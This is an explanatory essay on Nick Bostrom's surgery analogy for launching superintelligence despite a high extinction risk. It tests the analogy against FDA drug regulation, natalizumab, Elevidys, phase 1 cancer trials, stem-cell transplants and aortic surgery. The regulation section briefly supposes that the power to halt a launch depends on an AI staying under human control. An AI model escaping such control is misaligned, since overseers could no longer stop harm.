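# High-risk medical treatment as an analogy for accepting AI catastrophe risk

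## The comparison between building superintelligence and risky surgery

The surgery analogy is an argument about whether and when to build artificial intelligence far more capable than humans. According to the argument, even a large risk of killing everyone may be worth taking, for the same reason that a patient with a fatal illness may sensibly agree to an operation that could kill them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in a 2026 working paper, which drew attention partly because his earlier work, including the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, did much to establish the worry that advanced AI could end the human species.

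In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as a mind that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific invention, wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes chess computers, which are clever in only one domain, as well as corporations and the scientific community, which are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom uses the term alongside "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. He declines to define either term precisely, on the ground that the argument does not depend on their exact boundaries.

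### The heart patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who could have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might expect to live several more months, with a small but gradually rising risk of a fatal cardiac event each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of death within a few hours, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they value distant years relative to near ones, how much better they would feel once cured, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available soon.

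Bostrom writes that all of these considerations have "clear parallels" in the decision about superintelligence. He does not list the parallels, but most are apparent from the models in the rest of the paper.

| The patient | Humanity |
|---|---|
| Heart disease | Ageing, illness and other ordinary causes of death, plus threats to civilisation that do not come from AI |
| The operation | Launching superintelligence |
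| Death on the operating table | A launch that goes wrong and kills everyone |
| The surgeon's skill | The ability of developers to make the system safe |
| Waiting for a better surgeon | Delaying the launch while safety research continues |
| Recovery | A much longer life, with medicine that restores youthful health |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, since AI could spread through the economy in small steps. He treats launch as one event to make the structure of the reasoning clear, and expects that reasoning to carry over to messier cases. The comparison between surgeons and AI developers is looser. A heart surgeon operates on someone else using an established technique, whereas AI developers would be risking their own lives too, and much of the skill Bostrom hopes they will have depends on research that nobody has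 done yet.

### Russian roulette and the safe alternative

Bostrom offered the heart patient as a replacement for Russian roulette, the analogy that Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had used for the pursuit of superintelligence. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that nobody can control an AI able to improve itself. Control would require people to explain the system's choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions, and they think people cannot do this for a mind far beyond their own. They conclude that even an AI built to be benevolent would leave humanity playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". They recommend a pause, writing that "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence."

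Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the same image to make a different complaint. ITU News' *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* reports that at a media roundtable in April 2024, he called it unacceptable for private entities to play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". He used the image again in a February 2026 AFP interview, which Courthouse News ran as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities play Russian roulette.

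Russian roulette is senseless because the player can put the gun down and go home in good health. With one round in six chambers, the player dies about 17% of the time, but a heart patient with months to live might well accept an operation with that death rate, because the patient will die without it. So the dispute is about whether a world without superintelligence is safe. When Hunt and Yampolskiy write that there is no hurry, they assume it is at least safe enough to wait in.

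Bostrom sees the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", neither of them safe. He is mainly responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a global ban on advanced AI, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since most people who ever lived are already dead and the rest are due to follow within a few decades. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people every day, or about 62 million a year. In a world population of some 8.2 billion, a person picked at random has roughly one chance in 48,000 of dying on a given day. This risk accumulates like the heart patient's, though far more slowly. Bostrom adds that civilisation also faces some continuing risk of destruction from sources other than AI, and he expects that risk to grow.

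This argument answers Hunt and Yampolskiy better than it answers Russell. Russell charges that private firms are gambling with other people's lives for profit, and this charge does not depend on the status quo being safe. Similarly, a stranger's poor health would not excuse a surgeon who operated without asking.

### Existing people and future people

In Yudkowsky and Soares's slogan, "everyone dies" means that everyone dies together and nobody comes after, while in Bostrom's it means that everyone now living dies in turn, as every earlier generation has, and leaves descendants. A WIRED interviewer raised this difference with Bostrom in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'* (May 2026). He replied that he had "obviously been very concerned" with extinction, but that the paper was about what would be best for the people who exist now.

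Two views in moral philosophy underlie this exchange. People who hold a *person-affecting view* judge a choice only by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. People who hold an *impersonal view* also count the lives of future people whose existence depends on the choice. Both will see human extinction as terrible because it kills some eight billion people, but those who hold the impersonal view will add the loss of every generation that would have followed, which may be far larger.

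*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. At the top of the version he posted on the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom admits that this later work "might never get done", and stresses that anyone who wants to know the best timeline all things considered would have to bring in other important factors. The restriction matters a great deal. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays to a technology could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. The newer paper also sets aside what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, including the possibility that the world is a simulation and the moral status of digital minds.

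The standpoint even affects the meaning of *P(doom)*, the usual shorthand for the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. In a note to the LessWrong version, Bostrom observes that it could also mean the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. A 10% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that one person in ten dies would then both be a P(doom) of 10%. The two have the same effect on the average life expectancy of people now alive, but on an impersonal view the first is much worse because it also puts every later generation at risk.

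Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support "any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody can directly set the date of superintelligence and a badly executed pause could itself do harm. He still offers a practical guideline, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is within reach and then being prepared to slow down briefly before deploying it in full.

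### The argument in numbered premises

Bostrom presents the heart patient as an illustration and not as a formal argument. To reach a conclusion about AI, however, the illustration needs premises something like these:

1. The patient will die of the condition if nobody treats it.
2. A successful operation would give the patient a far longer life, and probably a better one.
3. No safer treatment will do as well in the time the patient has left.
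4. In such cases doctors and patients accept treatments with a high death rate, and they are right to.
5. Humanity's position with regard to superintelligence is like the patient's in the respects that matter.
6. Therefore it can be right to launch superintelligence even when P(doom) is high.

Bostrom focuses mostly on the benefit of superintelligence and the calculations that follow from it. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, an immediate launch raises average life expectancy as long as P(doom) is below 97%. He gives less space to safer treatments. He accepts that an effective anti-ageing therapy that did not require superintelligence could considerably delay the best launch date, but he treats this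 as a variation on the main models and doubts that large reductions in mortality would come quickly. He offers no evidence for the claim about medical practice, such as death rates for bypass surgery or any other operation, and relies on the reader's general sense that very sick people may reasonably take large risks.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on that claim, and anyone who cares only about expected years of life can do it without the medical analogy. The analogy makes the gamble seem more familiar. A person who hears that a project has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone will probably reject it before hearing about the benefits. The same person may listen longer after being reminded that patients accept risks of this kind and that nobody thinks them reckless. But the comparison is convincing only if doctors and patients really do accept such odds, and for reasons that also apply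 to AI.

An argument by analogy infers that two cases which share some features also share another. Whether the shared features explain the further one matters more than how many there are. The heart patient and humanity will both die without intervention, and this similarity gives the analogy much of its strength because it is a large part of why the operation is reasonable. Both would also face a single dangerous moment, but that adds little, since the roulette player faces one too. Similarly, a difference between the cases matters only if it bears on why the operation is reasonable. If bypass surgery is acceptable partly because surgeons have performed it many thousands of times and know how often it kills, then the lack of any such record for superintelligence weakens the inference.

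By this test, Bostrom makes a modest claim and an ambitious one. The modest claim, that surgery resembles the situation more closely than roulette does, requires little beyond the first two premises. He needs all five to support the ambitious claim that humanity may reasonably accept a level of risk like that of surgery. His wording shifts from the modest claim to the ambitious one. He calls the heart patient "a better analogy" in the introduction and surgery for a fatal condition "the appropriate analogy" in the conclusions.

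### The dispute over framing

Early readers argued about this drift at least as much as about the models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, covered the paper in the widely read newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026). He explained the main variables fairly and noted that critics might compare a pause at the last moment to catching a falling knife. He did not mention that Bostrom had left future generations out of the calculation.

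In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted such readings. Kulveit expected people to use the paper as a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend. The modest claim would be that the calculation is correct under narrow assumptions, and the bold one would be a general feeling, conveyed by the surgery metaphor, that faster is better. Kulveit also objected that the analysis ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom called the prediction "plausible" and added that staying on message had never been his strength. He disagreed with the other objection, replying that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an adviser can still work out the trade-offs.

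Another commenter in the same thread objected to the wording. The commenter noted that the sentence calling surgery the appropriate analogy contains no "ifs" or "buts", although it holds only for someone who has already accepted a person-affecting view centred on welfare. That assumption also nearly settles the answer in advance, because if only the present generation's survival counts, and only AI can secure it, the present generation should gamble. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not argue that the view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He was isolating one element of a complicated ethics to see what follows from it. He told the second critic that it is worth tracing the consequences of several moral positions, as his earlier papers had done for the impersonal view. Some commenters defended him, pointing out that philosophers do this routinely.

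The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is less forgiving in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls the passage that limits Bostrom's paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as just the output of a calculation. He holds that writers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they postpone, particularly when the postponed half may come too late. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

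Bostrom stated the restriction in the abstract and again before the first model, so the charge that he concealed it fails. The complaint about the missing condition is harder to dismiss, because the analogy depends on that condition. If the patient is the set of people now alive, the patient is certainly dying. But if the patient is humanity as a continuing line of generations, ordinary deaths from age and illness do not threaten its life, and only the risk of some other catastrophe could make its condition fatal. Bostrom also states the result more firmly in the PDF than on LessWrong, though both texts are marked version 1.0. In the PDF he calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, and on LessWrong he calls it "plausible".

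## How drug regulators weigh deaths against benefits

Bostrom's argument relies on medicine accepting treatments with a high death rate, but he gives no evidence that it does. Drug regulation is a good place to look for evidence because a company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, and the FDA's reviewers write down why they accept a product that may kill some of the people who take it. A surgeon in the United States can try a new operation without a federal licence, so the reasons for taking the risk may never be shared outside the consulting room.

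The law allows the FDA to approve a drug only if it is safe and effective for the use on its label. Every drug can have adverse effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, as it explains in its final guidance to companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023).

### The framework, row by row

FDA reviewers set out this judgement in a table with four rows and two columns, one for the evidence and its uncertainties and the other for their conclusions and reasons.

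Drug reviewers first consider how common a condition is, how it progresses, how often it kills and what it is like to live with. They then look at current treatments, including non-drug treatments and drugs prescribed outside their approved uses, to see what needs remain unmet. A new drug may have a strong case if it helps people who do not respond to the usual treatment, even when that treatment works well for most patients.

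In the benefit row, reviewers ask how good the trials were, whether they measured something that matters to patients, how large the effect was and how long it lasted. They also look at how the effect varied between patients, since a drug with a modest average effect may give a few patients many extra years.

The last row covers risk and its management. For each harm, reviewers consider how severe and likely it is, whether it is reversible and how sure they are that the drug causes it. They also ask whether doctors can predict, monitor or prevent it. The FDA can require a boxed warning on the label, further studies after approval, or a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy", which can restrict who prescribes and receives the drug. If nobody has tested a proposed safeguard in a trial, reviewers treat that as a further uncertainty.

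The FDA weighs the rows without a formula and describes the outcome as a "qualitative, subjective judgment". Companies may submit models that put benefits and harms on a single scale, which may inform reviewers but do not determine the decision. Bostrom's central calculation, which compares expected years of life with and without a launch, would be one of these supplementary analyses. Reviewers would also ask how reliable its input figures were.

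### Why there is no maximum death rate

The guidance does not set a number of deaths above which the FDA must refuse a drug. A drug that killed one user in a thousand would be unacceptable for hay fever, but that risk might be of little concern in treating aggressive leukaemia. The FDA accepts more risk when patients have no other therapy, and less when safer options exist or when the drug is meant to prevent disease in people who may be healthy.

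This principle also appears in the FDA's rules on drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses, which begin at 21 CFR 312.80. The FDA issued them in October 1988, when people with AIDS were demanding faster access to experimental drugs. It based them on the observation that doctors and patients are "generally willing to accept greater risks or side effects" when an illness threatens life. Life-threatening diseases, as the rules define them, include any in which "the likelihood of death is high unless the course of the disease is interrupted". Bostrom's heart patient fits that description, and the rules support the basic intuition behind the analogy.

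Under section 312.84, the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its known and potential risks and the need to answer remaining questions about it. Unanswered questions therefore count against a drug even when the patients are dying. The usual protections still apply, including animal studies before the first human trial, review by an ethics board and informed consent.

The FDA also judges a drug for the whole group of patients who would receive it. It may refuse a drug that some of them would willingly take, for instance when the benefits are modest or vary widely and doctors cannot easily predict or prevent serious, irreversible harm. A drug has a better chance of approval if reviewers can identify the patients who would benefit most or face the least risk. For some products, such as opioid painkillers, reviewers also consider the risk of misuse and accidental exposure among people who were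 never supposed to take them.

### What a company has to show first

The severity of a disease affects how much harm a drug's benefit can justify, but the company must first show that the drug works. Since 1962, when Congress tightened the law after the thalidomide disaster, companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug does what they claim. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA has traditionally looked for two such trials, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with supporting evidence.

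Companies gather this evidence in stages. After laboratory and animal work, a phase 1 trial gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 80 people, mainly to find a tolerable dose and identify side effects. A phase 2 trial tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients who have the disease. Phase 3 trials enrol several hundred to several thousand patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Companies move to a larger group only after results from a smaller one give them some reason to continue. Phase 4 studies follow approval and look for harms that the earlier trials were too small or too short to detect.

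For serious diseases, the FDA can depart from this sequence. Under the 1988 rules, a company and the agency may agree on a phase 2 trial that could provide enough evidence for a decision. *Accelerated approval* lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as the level of a protein, while the company runs a trial to confirm the benefit. For rare diseases, the FDA may accept small trials and wider margins of error. But it still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness, and surveys showing that patients would accept the risk cannot substitute for it.

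The evidence must also apply to a defined group. A drug's label names the disease it treats and often specifies the patients' age, genetic mutation or earlier treatment. Showing that a drug helps one group does not entitle a company to give it to everyone.

### Natalizumab and the sorting of patients by risk

The FDA's judgement of a drug can change as evidence of deaths comes in, as it did with natalizumab (Tysabri), a treatment for multiple sclerosis. In this disease, immune cells attack the insulation around nerves in the brain and spinal cord. Natalizumab stops many of these cells from passing from the bloodstream into the brain. The disease seldom kills quickly, so the main benefit of treatment is fewer relapses and slower worsening of disability.

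The FDA gave natalizumab accelerated approval in November 2004, based on one year of results from two trials designed to last two years. Chris Polman and colleagues published the full results of one trial in *A Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Natalizumab for Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (2006). Of 942 patients, 627 received natalizumab and the rest received a placebo. The drug cut the relapse rate by about two-thirds. Over two years, disability worsened in 17% of the patients on natalizumab, compared with 29% of those on placebo.

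In February 2005, three months after approval, the manufacturers suspended sales of natalizumab. Two trial patients who had taken it with another multiple sclerosis drug had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal or severely disabling, and one of them died. The JC virus, which many healthy adults carry without symptoms, causes PML. Natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain, which can let the virus multiply there. Investigators then found a third case, in a trial patient with Crohn's disease whose death doctors had attributed to a brain tumour.

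To find out how common the infection was, Tarek Yousry and colleagues examined 3,116 people who had received natalizumab in trials (*Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, 2006). They found no further confirmed cases and put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months' treatment. Because this estimate was based on only three cases, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. The original trials could easily have missed a risk of this size. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 53% chance that none of 627 patients will have it.

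Patients told an FDA advisory committee in March 2006 that they wanted natalizumab back, and the committee voted unanimously for its return. The FDA allowed sales again that June, with a boxed warning and a restricted programme called TOUCH. Prescribers, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to enrol, and doctors had to check patients for signs of infection at fixed intervals. Under the label, doctors were to use the drug alone, and generally only for people who had not done well on other treatments.

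Wider use then produced many more cases. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (2012), Gary Bloomgren and colleagues counted 212 among 99,571 treated patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. The rate was twice the 2006 estimate, yet natalizumab stayed on sale, partly because doctors could now tell much better which patients were at risk. The risk depended on whether a blood test found antibodies to the JC virus, whether the patient had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and how long the treatment had lasted.

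| Antibodies to JC virus | Earlier immune-suppressing drugs | Months on natalizumab | Estimated PML cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Any | 0.09 or fewer |
| Yes | No | 1–24 | 0.56 |
| Yes | No | 25–48 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 1–24 | 1.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 25–48 | 11.1 |

The highest risk is more than a hundred times the lowest. A patient without antibodies can take natalizumab with little risk of PML, while one in the bottom row may decide to switch to another treatment. Because natalizumab is a monthly infusion, patients can also stop when their risk rises. The average risk across all patients, which looked important in 2005, was a poor guide to almost any individual patient's risk. Doctors could learn this only by treating tens of thousands of people and studying those who developed PML.

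### Elevidys and the patients who cannot walk

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mostly affects boys. Patients' muscles lack working dystrophin, a protein that helps keep muscle cells intact. Most patients lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties. Elevidys uses a modified virus to carry the gene for a shortened form of dystrophin into the muscles. Patients receive it as a single infusion, so they cannot stop treatment if something goes wrong.

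The evidence of benefit was weaker for Elevidys than for natalizumab. The FDA first gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023, for patients who could still walk (NeurologyLive, 2025). A placebo-controlled phase 3 trial in 125 boys then missed its main goal (Clinical Trials Arena). After a year, the treated boys scored only 0.65 points better on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been chance. In 2024 the FDA nevertheless gave full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. Peter Marks, who then ran the responsible FDA centre, overruled agency reviewers to grant these approvals, citing encouraging results on the trial's secondary measures.

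In 2025 two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with the gene therapy Elevidys. Its manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying it for such patients in June. A third patient, a 51-year-old with limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, later died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. According to the patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), Sarepta said the dose and manufacturing process were also different.

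On 18 July, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, but gave way three days later, citing the need for a good working relationship with the regulator, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. Another boy had died in Brazil, but investigators there and at the FDA concluded that Elevidys was not the cause. By 30 July, Sarepta had resumed shipments for patients who could walk, as the blood and biotherapies association AABB reported in *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

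Duchenne families had been pressing the FDA for access to treatments for a decade. In 2016 dozens of patients and relatives spoke at a public meeting in favour of Exondys 51, an earlier Sarepta drug. Its 24-week placebo comparison had involved twelve boys, eight on the drug and four on placebo. The FDA approved the drug that year over the objections of some of its own scientists. When Elevidys shipments stopped in 2025, parents again argued, like the heart patient, that waiting also does harm, because their sons were losing muscle they would never regain, and that families who bore the risk and understood it should be able to choose.

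The FDA accepted that argument for patients who can walk and rejected it for those who cannot. In November 2025 it approved a new label that carries a boxed warning about fatal liver failure and limits Elevidys to patients aged four or older who can walk. The label advises weekly liver tests for at least three months and staying near a suitable hospital for at least two months. The agency also ordered Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year to measure the risk of liver injury.

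By that month, Sarepta Therapeutics had counted more than 1,100 people treated worldwide. Two deaths among them is a rate of less than 0.2%, but the rate must have been higher among patients who could not walk, since both deaths were in that smaller group. These patients also had more advanced disease. They lost access first because their risk was higher and the evidence that Elevidys helped them was thinner. If tolerance for risk depended only on how ill people were and how few options they had, these patients should have been the last to lose access.

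The division still stood in the second half of 2026. In January, Sarepta reported that treated boys in the phase 3 trial had done significantly better on key measures of movement after three years (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients*, 2026). These results strengthen the case for patients who can walk, but the boys on placebo had received Elevidys after the first year, so the trial no longer had an untreated comparison group. For patients who cannot walk, the company is trying to make the treatment safer by adding sirolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, to protect the liver. It began enrolling about 25 of them in a study in March (*Sarepta Announces that Screening and Enrollment are Underway in ENDEAVOR Cohort 8*, 2026). In August, it expected to fill the study by the end of the year and to have 12-week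 results in early 2027 (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026).

### A dying patient's right to an untested drug

Abigail Burroughs, a student at the University of Virginia, died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. She had tried and failed to get experimental cancer drugs that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA. The Alliance argued that mentally competent, terminally ill adults with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed phase 1 trials, if their doctors advised it and the makers were willing to sell.

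A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Alliance in 2006, two to one, but the full court reversed that decision eight to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Judge Thomas Griffith wrote for the majority that a right to experimental drugs was not deeply rooted in American history and tradition, because governments had long regulated drugs for safety. The Alliance had compared its members to people who use force in self-defence, which the law permits even when it is dangerous. The majority answered that these drugs had not been shown to be safe or effective, so nobody could call them necessary to save a life. Phase 1 trials provide some evidence about dosage and side effects, but little about whether a drug works.

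Judge Judith Rogers dissented because she thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. She saw the issue as whether people may try to save their own lives, a freedom with a long history in the common law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008. It had already addressed a related question in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), which concerned laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy made from apricot kernels. The justices unanimously held that the drug laws contained no exception for the terminally ill. They reasoned that a drug is unsafe, even for a dying patient, if its potential to kill or injure is "not offset by the possibility of therapeutic benefit".

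The 2007 ruling denied a constitutional right but left Congress and the FDA free to grant access. Under the FDA's *expanded access* rules, a seriously ill patient may receive an unapproved drug outside a trial if there is no satisfactory alternative and the FDA finds that the potential benefit justifies the risks. The treatment must not interfere with the trials that would show whether the drug works. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses obtain certain drugs without the FDA's permission. The drug must still have completed a phase 1 trial and remain under active development, and the manufacturer can refuse to supply it.

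So a fatal diagnosis and a willing patient are not enough to make an untested treatment available. Bostrom, in his reply to Jan Kulveit, says the patient presumably makes the final decision. Patients do decide whether to take a drug, but a regulator usually decides first whether a doctor may offer it. Burroughs was also seeking a treatment that endangered only herself.

### The conditions attached to the risk

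Drug regulation supports the surgery analogy. A company can legally sell a drug that will probably kill some of its users, with no fixed limit on how many, if the disease is severe enough and the benefit large enough. Someone who rejects superintelligence solely because it carries a risk of death applies a stricter rule than the FDA applies to medicines.

The FDA approves high-risk drugs only under certain conditions. A company must name the disease and the patients, and show in controlled trials that the drug helps them. Doctors must watch for harm, and someone must be able to halt the treatment if harm appears. In Bostrom's models, the disease is ageing and ordinary illness. The main benefit, a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, is projected from an assumed death rate, whereas a drug company would have to test such a claim in trials. His advice to slow down briefly before full deployment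 would leave some room for testing and monitoring. The power to halt treatment is harder to reproduce with AI, because it depends on the AI staying under human control. Withdrawal can be difficult even for drugs, as when the manufacturer of Elevidys at first refused the FDA's request to stop shipments.

A defender of the analogy could reply that the FDA is too cautious, so its practice doesn't show what is right. Economists have argued for decades that the agency is too cautious. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall. Regulators also have a reason to err on the side of refusal, because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than people who die waiting for a good one. If these arguments are correct, the FDA's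 conditions may be too strict. But this reply makes the analogy less appealing, because part of its appeal was that accepting a large risk of death for a large benefit is already ordinary, respectable medical practice.

The manufacturers took natalizumab off the market over a danger that proved to be about 1 in 1,000, and the FDA narrowed the use of Elevidys after two deaths among some 1,100 patients. Both risks were far below even one in ten. Under Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance of death would be acceptable. Any medical precedent for accepting a risk that high has to come from treatments that doctors already know to be far more dangerous than these two drugs.

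## Death rates accepted in cancer treatment and surgery

Doctors use some treatments that kill a far larger share of patients than natalizumab or Elevidys did. Patients who receive a donor's bone marrow or have a torn aorta repaired commonly face a risk of death above 10%. As with drugs, these risks have to be compared with how similar patients fare without the treatment.

### Phase 1 cancer trials

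People who join phase 1 cancer trials are in much the same position as the patient in Bostrom's analogy. Naoko Takebe of the US National Cancer Institute says in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials* that patients can usually enrol only if they have run out of standard treatments or cannot have them. Their outlook is poor. Among 414 phase 1 patients at a cancer centre in Singapore, 17% died within 90 days and half lived less than about ten months, according to *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors for Asian patients*.

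Experimental drugs kill few patients in phase 1 cancer trials. *Risks and benefits of phase 1 oncology trials, 1991 through 2002* (Horstmann, McCabe and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 460 trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute and found that toxic effects killed 0.49% of 11,935 participants. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covered trials from 2000 to 2019 and found that 0.7% of 13,847 patients died from effects that investigators thought were at least possibly due to the treatment. During these later trials, 8.0% of patients died from any cause, most of them because their cancer progressed.

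Investigators keep the rate low by raising doses slowly. Most of the later trials used the 3+3 design, in which doctors give a dose to three patients and move to a higher one only if none of them has a serious reaction. If one does, doctors give the same dose to three more patients and stop raising it if a second patient has a serious reaction.

The chance of benefit is also small. In the earlier trials, 10.6% of the patients assessed had a response, meaning that their tumours shrank substantially or disappeared. In trials of a single new chemotherapy drug, the classic phase 1 study, only 4.4% responded. Chihara and colleagues found that the response rate rose from 9.6% in 2000–05 to 18.0% in 2013–19, while the rate of treatment-related death stayed the same. But results varied greatly between cancers, and fewer than 3% of patients with pancreatic cancer responded. Response rates measure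 changes in tumour size, and a patient whose tumour shrinks for a few months may not live any longer.

Children's trials carry a higher risk. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* reports that about one child in 50 dies from the drug and one in ten responds. Even so, the risks in phase 1 research are all far below those that Bostrom's models allow. Participants are close to death, and many might well accept more danger than investigators permit, but researchers have not risked giving them high doses of unproven drugs.

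### Donor stem-cell transplants

Doctors accept much higher death rates from donor stem-cell transplants, which can cure leukaemia and some other blood diseases. They first give the patient chemotherapy, often with radiation, to kill cancerous cells and make room for new marrow, then infuse the donor's blood-forming stem cells. The donor's immune cells help destroy any remaining cancer, but they may also attack the patient's skin, gut and liver, a complication called graft-versus-host disease. Patients are vulnerable to infection for months, and the chemotherapy and radiation can damage their organs. Specialists count deaths from these causes as *non-relapse mortality*, meaning deaths among patients whose cancer has not come back.

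At a large transplant centre in Seattle, non-relapse mortality in the first 200 days fell from about 30% for patients treated in the mid-1990s to 16% in 2003–07 and 11% in 2013–17. Doctors there had moved to gentler preparatory treatment, lower doses of steroids and better control of infections, although nobody can say how much each change contributed. The later patients were older and had more other illnesses, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing healthier patients. *Haematopoietic stem cell transplantation outcomes for teenage and young adult patients* (2026) reports a similar improvement in Britain, where the risk of non-relapse death was about 6% lower with each successive year of transplant.

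These transplants remain dangerous, and many fail to cure the patient. In the most recent Seattle group, 44% of patients relapsed within three years and 39% died from any cause. *Late treatment-related mortality versus competing causes of death after allogeneic transplantation* covered patients with a bone-marrow disorder or a leukaemia that developed from an earlier illness. Half of those who relapsed died within 4.6 months of relapsing.

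Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the cancer is to return without a transplant. In 2012 Jan Cornelissen and colleagues at the European LeukemiaNet, a research network, published a scale for patients with acute myeloid leukaemia who were in remission after their first treatment. If the risk of relapse after chemotherapy alone was 35–40%, they favoured a transplant only when the expected non-relapse mortality was below about 10–15%. For the most aggressive forms, in which more than 90% of patients relapse without a transplant, they would accept non-relapse mortality approaching 40%.

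Patients whose leukaemia never goes into remission are worse off still, because few live long on further chemotherapy. *Long-term follow-up of patients with acute myeloid leukemia* covers patients who had a transplant after their initial chemotherapy had failed. Within five years, 29% had died without a relapse and 45% had relapsed. Survival was 30% at five years and 22% at ten. Of the treatments discussed here, this is the closest to the gamble in Bostrom's paper. Without a transplant, the patient is almost certain to die soon. With one, the patient has roughly a three-in-ten chance of dying from the treatment or its after-effects, but may gain decades if it works.

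### Repair of a torn aorta

Some emergency operations carry a similar risk over only a few days. One is the repair of a *type A dissection* of the aorta, the large artery that carries blood out of the heart. In this condition, blood breaks through the lining of the aorta's first section and forces the layers of the wall apart. The patient often dies when the weakened wall ruptures and blood fills the sac around the heart, stopping the heart from pumping. Surgeons open the chest and replace the damaged section with a fabric tube.

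Evangelista, Maldonado and colleagues (2016), in *Insights from the International Registry of Acute Aortic Dissection*, report that the share of surgical patients who died in hospital fell from 25% to 18% between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Among patients treated only with drugs, mainly to lower blood pressure, it stayed at 57%. Surgical results were worse at three European centres, where 24% of the 601 patients operated on between 2008 and 2021 died, according to *Surgical Strategy for the Repair of Acute Type A Aortic Dissection*.

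Nobody has randomly assigned patients with a torn aorta to surgery or drugs, so the difference between 18% and 57% overstates how much surgery helps. *Early Mortality in Type A Acute Aortic Dissection* (2022), which used data from the same registry, reports that 4.4% of patients due for surgery died within 48 hours, compared with 23.7% of those managed without it. The second group was ten years older on average, and doctors had ruled out surgery for most of them because of age or other illnesses. According to *Medical Management of Three Patients with an Acute Type A Aortic Dissection*, doctors traditionally learned that half of untreated patients die within two days and three-quarters within a week. An 18% operative death rate compares well with those figures, even if the true ones are considerably lower.

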